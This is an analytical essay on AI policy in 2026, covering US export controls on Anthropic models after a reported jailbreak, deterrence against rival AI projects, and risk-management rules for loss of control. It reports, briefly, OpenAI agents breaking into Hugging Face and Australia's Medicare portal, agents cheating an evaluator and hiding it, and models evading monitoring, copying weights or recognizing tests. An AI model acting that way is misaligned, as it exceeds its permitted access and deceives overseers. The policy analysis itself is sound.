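Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter placing export controls on Fable 5 and its more restricted relative, Mythos 5. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and then acted because another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos (bypassed its safeguards). In a statement carried by MLex (2026), Anthropic attributed the discovery to Amazon researchers and said it concerned Fable 5.

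The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models anywhere in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers. The public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The same essay raises the unsettled question of whether a company exports anything when its model answers a question from someone abroad.

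Ten days after Trump signed an order that avoided creating a compulsory licence, one of his departments secretly imposed such a licence on a single company under a different law. By Floyd's test of changed behaviour, this is probably the clearest securitization of AI so far.

The controls fail the no-rival test in the form the government chose, because a jailbreak works equally well in any country and a misaligned model is a risk whatever its user's nationality. Better safeguards would have been worth having even if China were not a rival, and if the existing ones were too weak, the sensible step was to withdraw the model from everyone until Anthropic had fixed them. That is more or less what happened, but only because Anthropic chose to shut off access for all users. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government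 lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company had added safeguards.

Read literally, the letter also barred foreign safety testers such as AISI, whose work with Mythos 5 the following month exposed some of the most worrying behaviour of the year. A week into the controls, OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal. The controls restricted which foreigners could use Anthropic's models, so they did not address an attack on a foreign government by another American company's agent.

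When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote of ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). AI researchers mean something different by the word. A model could suit American interests, in the sense that only approved customers had it, and still resist being switched off.

The episode changed how companies release models. At first, only American organizations regained access to Mythos 5, and Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Leicht doubts that any sane developer will now release a leading model without asking the government. If Leicht is right, the United States now has something close to a licensing system, but no published standard that a model has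 to meet.

Wæver's worry that officials may use security powers for their own ends also applies. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. RUSI points out that a company in that position has little power to refuse a "voluntary" request. A government could use its leverage over such a company to demand safer models or, just as easily, fewer restrictions.

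On 4 October, Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to a Washington Examiner report that month. It isn't clear from the announcement alone whether the task force passes the no-rival test. It could investigate American models that ignore their instructions, or it could concentrate on China's progress, which an intelligence chief is better placed to do.

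### Speed, weak rules and self-fulfilling predictions

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks the language of an AI race has become mainly an argument against regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety rules because they believe that a lead over their rival will make them more secure and that they can "win first, tidy up later". In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said was necessary to avoid losing to China, but it never became law. Similarly, China's final 2023 rules for generative AI dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement, though they kept strict controls on content.

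Sacrificing safety rules to get ahead makes sense only if the lead will last, if rules slow innovation, and if racing makes a country safer. Abiri disputes all three assumptions. The measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. A country that scraps its safety rules may therefore lead for only a few months but lose the rules permanently. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, which needs a lead long enough to allow a pause.

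The figures are also a problem for Abiri's argument. If capabilities spread this quickly, strict rules in one country gain only a few months before a less careful laboratory abroad builds the same thing. This supports an agreement between countries more than it supports one country regulating alone.

Abiri's evidence that rules needn't slow innovation is weaker for the most dangerous systems. Much of the research concerns environmental regulation, which pushed carmakers to build cleaner cars. But a rule that forbids training a system until somebody shows it to be safe is meant to slow development. A better argument for regulating now is that a misaligned AGI might be impossible to bring back under control, so rules adopted after the race would come too late.

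Some proponents of racing reply that researchers can learn to align advanced systems only by working on them. Abiri answers that researchers already have full access to models that deceive people and exploit loopholes, and still can't reliably correct them. This shows that access isn't enough, though it may still be necessary. Abiri more usefully suggests letting the research continue under compulsory tests and staged release, much as biologists agreed in 1975 on containment rules for recombinant DNA experiments.

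It is hard to know how much the argument that regulation helps China has weakened AI rules, because companies resisted regulation long before the AI race. Abiri's examples include Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Without this argument, companies would presumably find another, but it might not work as well, because few politicians want to be seen as helping a rival win.

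In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht instead criticizes people who predict that the security services will inevitably take over AI. Leicht argues that once enough influential people say this, others rewrite their proposals to fit. Think tanks start talking about security because everyone else is, and funding follows. People then neglect the question of whether securitization is a good idea.

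The people making the prediction often have something to gain from it. Established AI companies could more easily keep out newcomers if they had close ties to the government, and defence contractors would get more work. Safety advocates might hope that Republicans who won't regulate a commercial product will regulate a strategic one. Leicht warns that this could backfire, because a military race gives developers more reason to cut corners than a commercial one does. Secrecy would also let officials dismiss outside experts as uninformed, and would be hard to undo.

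When Leicht wrote this in 2025, there was little evidence for a takeover. Trump had just presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, almost entirely in civilian terms. By the summer of 2026, Leicht had concluded that securitization "will proceed". The prediction was coming true, but that doesn't make it self-fulfilling. In a later essay, Leicht attributes much of the shift to models becoming capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, getting involved because small banks were worried about hackers.

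Earlier talk may have had more influence on the form of the response. The break-ins of 2026 gave governments good reason to test models before release, but they didn't require the NSA to set the threshold or the government to classify it. Leicht notes that after the Hugging Face incident two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, got the job of examining what had gone wrong at OpenAI. An intelligence agency might have done the job less well, and outsiders would have found it hard to tell if it had.

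### How fear of a rival can make everyone safer

The export controls were crude but fast. Within 18 days of the letter, a company that had refused to pause its release had strengthened its safeguards. Australia, by comparison, expects to introduce its AI safety legislation in 2027, about a year after the Medicare breach. Many people who dislike security powers would want them available if a dangerous model were about to spread.

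Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that a government acting only for its own citizens can also protect everyone else. Suppose a government fears that terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon. It requires developers in its territory to limit what their models can do in biology, and it tightens the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It does this to protect its own population, but preventing a pandemic protects other countries too.

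This is an example of positive linkage, an idea they take from Buzan and Wæver. It arises when states fear the same danger and don't see one another as the danger. National measures can then help bring about international ones, and it is easier to get one government to act first than to start with all of them. The American renunciation of biological weapons, for example, helped bring about the convention against them.

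Loss of control fits this pattern quite well. If the US government had feared what American AI agents might do to Americans, it might have required OpenAI to supervise its internal agents more closely. The same rule could have protected Australia's Medicare portal, even if nobody in Washington had been thinking about Australia.

The cases in which a government does see a rival as the danger are more surprising. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells imagine that the United States makes its leading AI companies protect their model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so that China can't copy them. This would also keep the weights from terrorists and could reduce the chance that AI progress speeds up uncontrollably. Others would therefore benefit, but this isn't positive linkage in the strict sense because the two countries still want opposite things.

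Protecting model weights partly passes the no-rival test. Criminals would want to steal the weights even if China were not a rival, and defences that make them harder for outsiders to copy should also make it somewhat harder for a misaligned model to copy itself out. But those defences won't be enough, because the model is already inside the system, and they don't change how it behaves there.

Keeping out a great power's spies is also far harder than keeping out criminals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think it could take years and would drive away much of the talent at American companies, most of which have more than a tenth of their research positions filled by Chinese nationals. They would settle for security that stops well-funded terrorists and insiders. Christiano's plan for a pause needs security against state spies, because he worries about theft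 by China.

Whether other countries benefit depends on how a government describes the threat and what it then does, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude. The June controls reflected fear of both AI's capabilities and rivals, which is why the letter was about foreigners but the solution involved safeguards.

### Deterring a rival's AI project

The no-rival test gives its strangest result for *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, a prominent advocate of AI safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the AI company Scale AI, which had a defence contract. *Superintelligence Strategy* counts loss of control as a threat to national security, along with rival states and terrorists, but it proposes to deal with much of the risk of losing control by having rival states threaten each other.

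Hendrycks and colleagues most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI takes over AI research completely. An AI that did world-class research at 100 times human speed could be copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and safeguards would have to keep pace. They think that if people started such a process at full speed, losing control would be "highly likely and the default".

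They also think rivalry could make leaders willing to try it. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. Officials who believe the alternative is defeat might accept a greater than 10% risk of losing control of AI.

Deterrence is supposed to stop states from trying to build superintelligence alone. Suppose the United States starts a secret project to do so. China's leaders reason that China may not survive if the Americans lose control of the superintelligence, and will be at their mercy if they keep it, so China has a reason to stop the project either way. It could begin by spying, then quietly corrupt the training data or the model. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling and power supply and, as a last resort, use missiles.

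The United States would struggle to protect a major AI project from Chinese sabotage. Data centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles, and burying one could make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Insiders could still sabotage it. Knowing this, the United States doesn't start the project, and the same reasoning restrains China. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They believe it already exists by default and requires only that governments understand their position, without a treaty.

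This scheme depends on a rival more completely than any other measure, because the rival enforces it. Yet one of the dangers it addresses is AI that nobody controls. Rivalry often gives governments a reason to speed up, but here it would give them a reason to hold back. The scheme also avoids the obstacle that Sears found in his historical cases, because leaders would only have to fear each other, not put humanity above their own country. It is also a strong argument against the commission's Manhattan Project, which satellites could easily spot and China would have good reason to attack.

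The main objection is that a threat of this kind works only if each side can tell in time when the other has crossed the line. Missile silos are easy to identify, but an AI doing AI research may run on the same chips, in the same buildings, as an AI answering customers' questions. Abiri, who isn't discussing this scheme, argues that AGI development is much harder to verify than nuclear weapons because it takes place inside commercial clouds, and that rivals will act on rumours. OpenAI itself took weeks to discover what its own agent had done to Medicare, so a foreign spy reading all its staff's messages during that time would not have found out either.

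If China waited for certainty before attacking, the Americans might already have lost control, but if it acted on a false alarm, it would have attacked a nuclear power over a data centre that posed no such danger. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells list a pre-emptive strike on data centres among the extreme dangers of national securitization, whereas MAIM relies partly on the prospect of such a strike to keep the peace.

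Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate some of this and want governments to make clear in advance which actions would provoke which response, to put large data centres far from cities and to allow inspections. An AI system might do the inspecting and report only whether a site had kept the rules, so that no secrets leaked. These are good ideas, but they require the cooperation that the scheme was supposed to do without. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves dismiss a voluntary halt to AI development as unworkable partly because nobody could verify it. They reply that the threat of sabotage would give each side a reason to let inspectors in. That may be true, but the inspections would have to work before anyone could safely rely on the threat.

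Deterrence also influences governments but can't influence a misaligned system, so at best it discourages people from building one. Hendrycks and colleagues also consider a gradual loss of control, in which companies and armies come to depend on AI too heavily to switch it off. In that case a foreign power would see no single project to sabotage, and it would probably be growing dependent on AI itself. For systems already in use or under development, they propose monitoring, isolation from outside networks and training that makes models more honest. A country would need all of these measures even if it had no rivals.

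## Managing loss of control as a risk: how it works and where it fails

Engineers certify aircraft and nuclear plants in much the same way. They list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how bad each failure would be, and set a level of risk they will tolerate. They test the system, add safeguards until the remaining risk is below that level, and only then decide whether to put it into service. Since 2023, AI companies and then regulators have adapted this process to the risk of losing control of AI.

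### The procedure in the EU's code

One of the most detailed versions of this approach is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are law. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls the code the default way for companies to show that they comply with those duties.

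Suppose a company that has signed the code is building a new model. It starts by identifying the risks, including loss of control, one of four that every signatory must consider. It examines the model's capabilities, such as evading oversight, copying itself or recognizing a test. It also examines the model's tendencies, including misalignment and resistance to having its goals changed, and its surroundings, such as the tools it can use and how closely people supervise it. These match the three factors that Bengio considers necessary for loss of control: capability, tendency and opportunity. The match is unsurprising, since Bengio was one of the experts who led the drafting.

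Next, the company estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Under the code, the estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". To decide what is tolerable, the company divides the danger into tiers, based mainly on capability, and plans the safeguards that each tier would require. At least one tier must be beyond what the model can do, and the company has to forecast when it will reach that tier. For example, the company might define a tier as the ability to switch off monitoring without anyone noticing, and decide that no model with that ability may have internet access.

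The company then tests the model. It has to leave a safety margin because tests can miss an ability, the model may improve later, and the model or its users might get around the safeguards. The company may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the procedure.

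This is riskification much as Corry describes it. Threat logic appears in the code's definition of insider threats, which covers "hostile operations" by AI models as well as by spies and disgruntled employees. Companies therefore have to plan for a model stealing its own weights.

The procedure is weakest before a model goes on sale. At that point it requires only lighter, often automated tests, unless those tests or an incident suggest that more testing is needed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal during development.

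### What other rules ask about the AI

California's Senate Bill 53 covers more of what happens inside companies. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it was the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI and took effect on 1 January 2026. The bill, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, and its list of causes includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user.

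The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Even if nobody is hurt, it counts as an incident when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The OpenAI agents that cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it might fit this description. The Medicare breach probably wouldn't count as an incident, because nobody was hurt and, as far as anyone has reported, the agent didn't deceive OpenAI.

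SB 53 doesn't set a tolerable level of risk. Each developer chooses its own thresholds, and the law requires it to publish and follow them. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a company that finds a more efficient method could build a dangerous model that the law doesn't cover.

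The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has two thresholds related to loss of control. A model reaches the first when people rely on it heavily, it has access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic thinks this is most likely to happen inside an AI company, where a model could influence how its successors are trained or tamper with evidence about their safety.

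The second threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company would reach it if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if automation seemed to be doubling the pace of progress. Suppose computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, one year would bring two years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

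At either threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its models won't cause a catastrophe. The developer might argue that the models can't carry out sabotage unnoticed, or that they show no tendency to deceive people. Such an argument keeps attention on the AI, but it depends on tests that a capable model may be able to manipulate.

Casper and Mindermann report that AI's ability to undermine oversight is already a major problem for safety testing. Companies also increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, so their staff may struggle to check whether the oversight works. The 2026 Singapore Consensus therefore calls for research on ways to verify such oversight, and it puts more weight on preparing society for failures than the previous year's version did. But Casper and Mindermann note that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Companies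 could therefore reduce the risk a good deal by applying these methods more consistently, even though they are imperfect.

### Where competitors come back in

All these rules would make sense even without a rival company or state, but companies tend to take rivals into account when deciding whether to stop.

OpenAI announced a new version of its safety framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company may adjust its requirements under this version if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. When it published a separate document on its legal duties in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

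In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise that, whatever its competitors did, it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not weaken any of its existing safeguards. Even so, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

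Under the current policy, Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to match its competitors' precautions if there is strong evidence that all competitors at a similar level have contained the risk. In other situations, it says it would strongly consider a pause but doesn't commit to one. It can also justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, though its board and an oversight trust must approve if it relies heavily on this argument.

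The reasoning behind this policy is respectable. If the most careful company stops and the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful company loses the chance to study the most advanced models. But suppose two companies with this policy are a month apart. Neither has a significant lead, so neither has to wait, although each would have waited if it had been far ahead. Each can truthfully say that it adds little to the danger the other has already created. Both could follow the policy and still produce a system that neither would have built without the other competing.

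The promise to match careful competitors could solve this problem, but only if each company has good evidence of what the other is doing. Independent inspectors with access to both companies would therefore be more useful than more promises. The EU code's rule on whether to proceed avoids the problem, because it makes no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful.

Most of the competitors in these clauses are other companies. Rival states come up more often when people explain why development must continue. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Two months later, Amodei (2026) proposed laws to that end in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but rejected a pause in development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states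 to build AI first".

The language of risk makes it easy to treat falling behind China as another risk to weigh against losing control of AI, which a company can reduce by going faster. In Amodei's essay, the risk of falling behind limits how much companies should slow down, but AI remains the main subject.

Even some people who want a pause accept a similar limit. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks reducing the danger to a very low level would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) therefore calls for an immediate pause in AI research and development and a serious attempt to negotiate with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

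Rivals can also cooperate to manage the risk. Casper and Mindermann argue that countries can share much of their safety research with little or no loss of competitive advantage. Contributors to the Singapore Consensus included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. However, sharing a method for detecting deception is much easier than agreeing to stop development, and it doesn't settle what a company should do when it detects deception.

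### A probability nobody can measure

Any estimate of the risk is partly guesswork because there are no past AI takeovers to calculate from. A safety procedure based on an invented number could be worse than none, because it gives false confidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how a company deals with this problem. It breaks the danger down into claims and gives verdicts in words. For example, it concludes that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It bases this verdict on four supporting claims, but in two of them it rates such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely" on the evidence they cover.

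Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. A model that recognized when it was being tested could undermine several of these claims at once, and the report lists undetected awareness of testing among its limitations. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude is the company's own AI, and its review is an example of the problem that Casper and Mindermann describe.

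Defenders of risk management can reply that a rough estimate is better than an unstated one because other people can challenge it. They can also say that a company doesn't need a probability to set a limit on what a model may be able to do. Under the EU code, the precautionary principle matters most where data are too poor for a complete assessment. These are good replies as long as companies respond to uncertainty by widening the safety margin, but they don't help if a company treats its failure to measure a risk as evidence that the risk is small.

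Even an accurate estimate can mislead people who judge one model at a time. Suppose each new generation of models has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a company or government accepts that risk 20 times. The chance of getting through all 20 generations safely is 0.98^20, or about 67%, which leaves about a 33% chance of at least one catastrophe. The people who approved each 2% risk may never have agreed to that total.

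The 2% figure is an illustration, and the calculation assumes that each generation carries a 2% risk regardless of how earlier ones turned out. The total would be only 2% if all the danger came from a single flaw that would appear in the first generation, but it could be well over 33% if later models were more dangerous because they were more capable.

Amodei objects to picturing AI development as rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because people can change the odds by building AI more carefully. This is a fair objection to assuming a constant 2% risk per generation. If the risk started at 2% and halved with each generation, the total over 20 generations would stay just under 4%. But someone has to show that the risk is falling. If it stayed constant, it could be only about 0.05% per generation to keep the total below 1%. Calling the risk "unlikely" doesn't show whether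 it is 0.05% or 2%.

A regulator could deal with this by limiting the total risk over many years and counting each new model's risk toward that limit. The EU code requires a company to judge the overall risk from a model, but not to add up the risks from all the models it expects to build.

### Who decides how much risk is tolerable

The company that releases a dangerous model gets the revenue, while everyone shares the danger, so critics of risk management complain that it trades human extinction against profit. Anthropic's policy refers to benefits to the world, not to the company, and Amodei's reasons for building AI include curing diseases. But the chief executive and a senior safety official normally make the final decision, and both work for a company whose income depends on its models.

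Almost every safety rule involves some trade-off. Speed limits, for example, allow some deaths in exchange for faster travel. Refusing to accept any risk can also do harm, as Aradau and van Munster showed for counter-terrorism. The objection to accepting some risk is stronger when it concerns consent. Drivers choose to get into a car, and voters can change the speed limit, but most people whose lives would be at stake in an AI takeover have no say in how much risk a company accepts.

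The EU code comes close to the fixed standard that Corry associates with riskification, because a company may proceed only if the risk is acceptable. Anthropic also has to explain in its risk reports whether the benefits justify the risks, which is closer to the bargaining of normal politics. But this bargaining takes place inside one company, without the opposition parties and voters that make it fair in a democracy.

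In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that AI companies have taken over a decision that belongs to society, namely which risks are acceptable. They compare AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped to develop modern risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risks and society's representatives should decide which are acceptable.

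Khlaaf and Myers West think that talk of an AI arms race with China has reversed this. Companies and AI safety organizations use such talk to justify adopting AI quickly, including in the armed forces, and accepting lower standards than engineers would apply to other critical systems. This could backfire, because unreliable AI in weapons or power grids would give an adversary more weaknesses to exploit.

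A limit that Starr recommended for nuclear power makes their comparison concrete. It allowed at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, or a yearly risk of one in 10,000 for each person. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone and one new generation of models appears each year, a 2% risk of catastrophe per generation of models would be 200 times Starr's limit, even before counting the loss of all future people.

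Khlaaf and Myers West focus mainly on military uses of AI and are sceptical of "existential" risks, which they see as another excuse for companies to write their own rules. But their argument about who should decide doesn't depend on that scepticism, because a company's claim to make a decision alone gets weaker as the decision puts more lives at risk.

They are less convincing if they object to companies setting any thresholds at all. Governments had set none, so the alternative at the time was probably no threshold. Under the EU code and SB 53, companies still choose their own limits but must disclose them to a regulator or the public, which at least gives politicians something specific to tighten. Talk of a race gives companies a reason to keep those limits loose, as Anthropic's change of policy shows. It can't be the only reason, because a company with strict limits would still lose customers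 to domestic competitors even if it had no foreign rival.

### When routine management is too slow

Risk management usually moves only as fast as its reviews and reports. Signatories of the EU code review their frameworks at least once a year, or sooner if they have reason to think the frameworks are inadequate. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If Christiano is right about the next three years, there may be time for only a few rounds of review and reporting.

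One response is to slow AI development so that the procedure can keep up. In November 2026, Amodei proposed legally requiring companies to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026) reports that the proposed wait would be 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic would start with 14 days. The company was also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

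Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon without knowing where the edge is. He argues that slowing down is not enough and that the driver has to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models lie ahead, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waiting periods would add up to only 12 weeks. Investors don't seem to have expected much of a sacrifice either, since Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news.

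The length of the delay matters less if people use it to learn something that could change the decision. Two weeks might be enough to discover that a model sabotages its monitoring, but not to work out why or how to stop it. A waiting period that ends on a fixed date whatever the tests show is only a postponement. It would be more useful if the company had to show by that date that the model was safe, and the wait continued if it couldn't.

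Risk management is therefore not inherently slow, though it can include long delays and outright refusals. But its ordinary procedures work only if someone has time to use them, and a quarterly report would come too late for an agent that is already copying itself to other machines.

### Emergency powers agreed in advance

Governments could decide in advance what counts as an emergency. Companies would follow the routine procedure until a specified event triggered stronger powers for a limited time. For example, a regulator might be able to stop all work on a model within hours. These powers would resemble extraordinary measures in their effects, but a legislature would have debated them openly before an emergency made people afraid.

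Anthropic recently provided a partial test of such a trigger. In a filing with the US financial regulator on 10 November 2026, it stated that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based this on its overall progress and what it expected from future models. The day before the filing, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model did not meet the threshold. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

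Anthropic deserves credit for acting on a forecast instead of waiting for proof. But crossing the threshold did not in itself oblige the company to stop anything, because its promise to delay depends on its lead over competitors. Anthropic had also revised the threshold in April and July, and admits in its policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company that writes the threshold, measures its own progress and declares the result could also change the threshold when it became inconvenient.

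A clearer trigger would be an event that outsiders can check, such as a model copying its weights to a machine outside the company, or a developer failing to stop an agent within an hour. Such events are harder to dispute, but they happen late, and a model that hides its activity might go undetected. Warning signs like a sudden jump in capability come earlier but are easier to dispute. It would make sense to respond to these early signs with milder measures, such as extra inspections and a halt to further training, and to reserve the power to shut down data centres for the clearer events.

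The company will usually know first, so it has to be able to stop its own systems without asking anyone. It also has reasons to keep quiet, and if reporting an incident leads directly to punishment, it may avoid looking for incidents. The EU code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is meant to reduce this fear. A regulator has less to lose from declaring an emergency, but it may hear about the problem too late, as Australia did. Officials can also choose the wrong target, as the American government did with its export controls in June.

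Outside evaluators working inside the companies could help with both problems. Amodei wants the law to require them, and Anthropic has begun working with some who have access similar to its employees'. If evaluators could report directly to a regulator, a company could not keep an incident secret by saying nothing. A workable rule might let either the company or the evaluators call a halt of a few hours, let the regulator extend it for several days, and require a court or legislature to approve anything longer.

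The people who declared the emergency should not be the only ones who can end it, since they may want to keep their new powers or be embarrassed to admit a false alarm. A time limit would force someone else to look at the evidence. Any renewal should depend on whether people have found every copy of the runaway system and can shut it down, because the system could still be running when the legal order expires. Under Anthropic's current policy, by contrast, a delay can end because a competitor has caught up, even if the company's model is no safer than before.

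An emergency law in one country would also leave laboratories elsewhere free to carry on. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps to set up an incident reporting hotline with China. An American official could use such a hotline to explain that a sudden shutdown of data centres was a response to an accident and not the start of an attack, and to ask China to search its networks for copies of the system.

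## What studies of texts and opinion show about attention

Rules about loss of control are mostly about AI, and rivals tend to come up in arguments about whether to stop. But this pattern comes from a few prominent documents, and other documents might show a different one. A few researchers have looked more systematically, either by counting which ideas appear together in policy texts or by showing people different messages and asking what worries them. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether describing the same danger as a threat or as a risk changes how much people think about rival states, though several studies come close.

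### Twenty-five American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 texts about AI from the United States. They found the official texts by searching the websites of executive departments for documents that explicitly connected AI with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They added statements by scientific organizations and think tanks, Aschenbrenner's essay, and articles from outlets such as CNN and the *New York Times*. They looked for speakers with enough authority to influence the debate, and included texts that didn't fit a simple account of it.

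They then labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They took most of the codes from securitization theory and added others after a first reading. "Security" was the most common code, used 1,367 times, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Threat" was used 383 times and "adversary" 255.

In Biden's 2023 executive order, "regulation" made up 20.32% of all codings and "militarization" 1.60%. In the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.34% and "militarization" 10.67%. The commission referred to China 696 times.

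Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also counted how often two codes occurred together across all 25 texts. These are some of their results:

| | Risk | Threat | Catastrophic | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 145 | 90 | 29 | 25 |
| Control | 106 | 14 | 41 | 13 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 0 | 18 |

Writers who discussed regulation often discussed risk too, but they mentioned an adversary in the same context only once, compared with 18 times for writers who discussed military matters. The "militarization" code was only about a quarter more common than the "regulation" code, which is far too little to explain the difference. "Militarization" also never occurred together with "catastrophic", which is odd because anyone who expects AI to decide wars has good reason to worry about what happens if it fails.

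The word "risk" is a poor sign that a writer is thinking about AI rather than about a rival, because it occurred with "militarization" more often than "adversary" did. Whether the writer proposes rules seems to be a better sign.

The code most relevant to loss of control is "control", which occurred with "catastrophic" 41 times, more than any other code in the published table. This may reflect writers' fear that people could lose control of AI, but "control" could also refer to arms control or export controls. The published tables cover 14 of the 30 codes, and none of these is specifically about loss of control, so the counts don't measure how much attention it received.

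### Other explanations for the pattern

Part of the link between threat language and rivals comes from how Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells sorted the texts. They treat a clear antagonist as a feature of threat logic, so a text that names an adversary is more likely to count as threat-based. The counts for "regulation" and "adversary" are better evidence because they don't depend on this sorting. The article reports no check on whether an independent coder would have labelled the passages the same way.

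A document's type and subject also affect how often each code appears. An executive order tells agencies what rules to write, so it will mention regulation often, whatever dangers the president fears. "Militarization" made up 43.7% of codings in a 2020 report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress. That was about four times its share in the commission's report. A neutral description of military AI could score as high on this code as a call for military action, so the code measures what a text is about as well as how it frames the danger.

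Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells discuss two further explanations. The first is that security bodies tend to write about threats and civilian departments about risks. The second is that most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term, while risk language was more common under Biden. They call the second explanation inconclusive, partly because Trump's 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government mostly followed risk logic. The contrast between the commission and Biden's order can't separate these explanations, since both the institution and the president were different. ChatGPT also came out between the two documents.

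Either explanation could account for both the policy and the wording. Analysts at a security agency write about adversaries because their job is to watch them. If an editor replaced every "threat" in their reports with "risk", the analysts would presumably keep watching the same countries. In that case the choice of frame would have little effect of its own.

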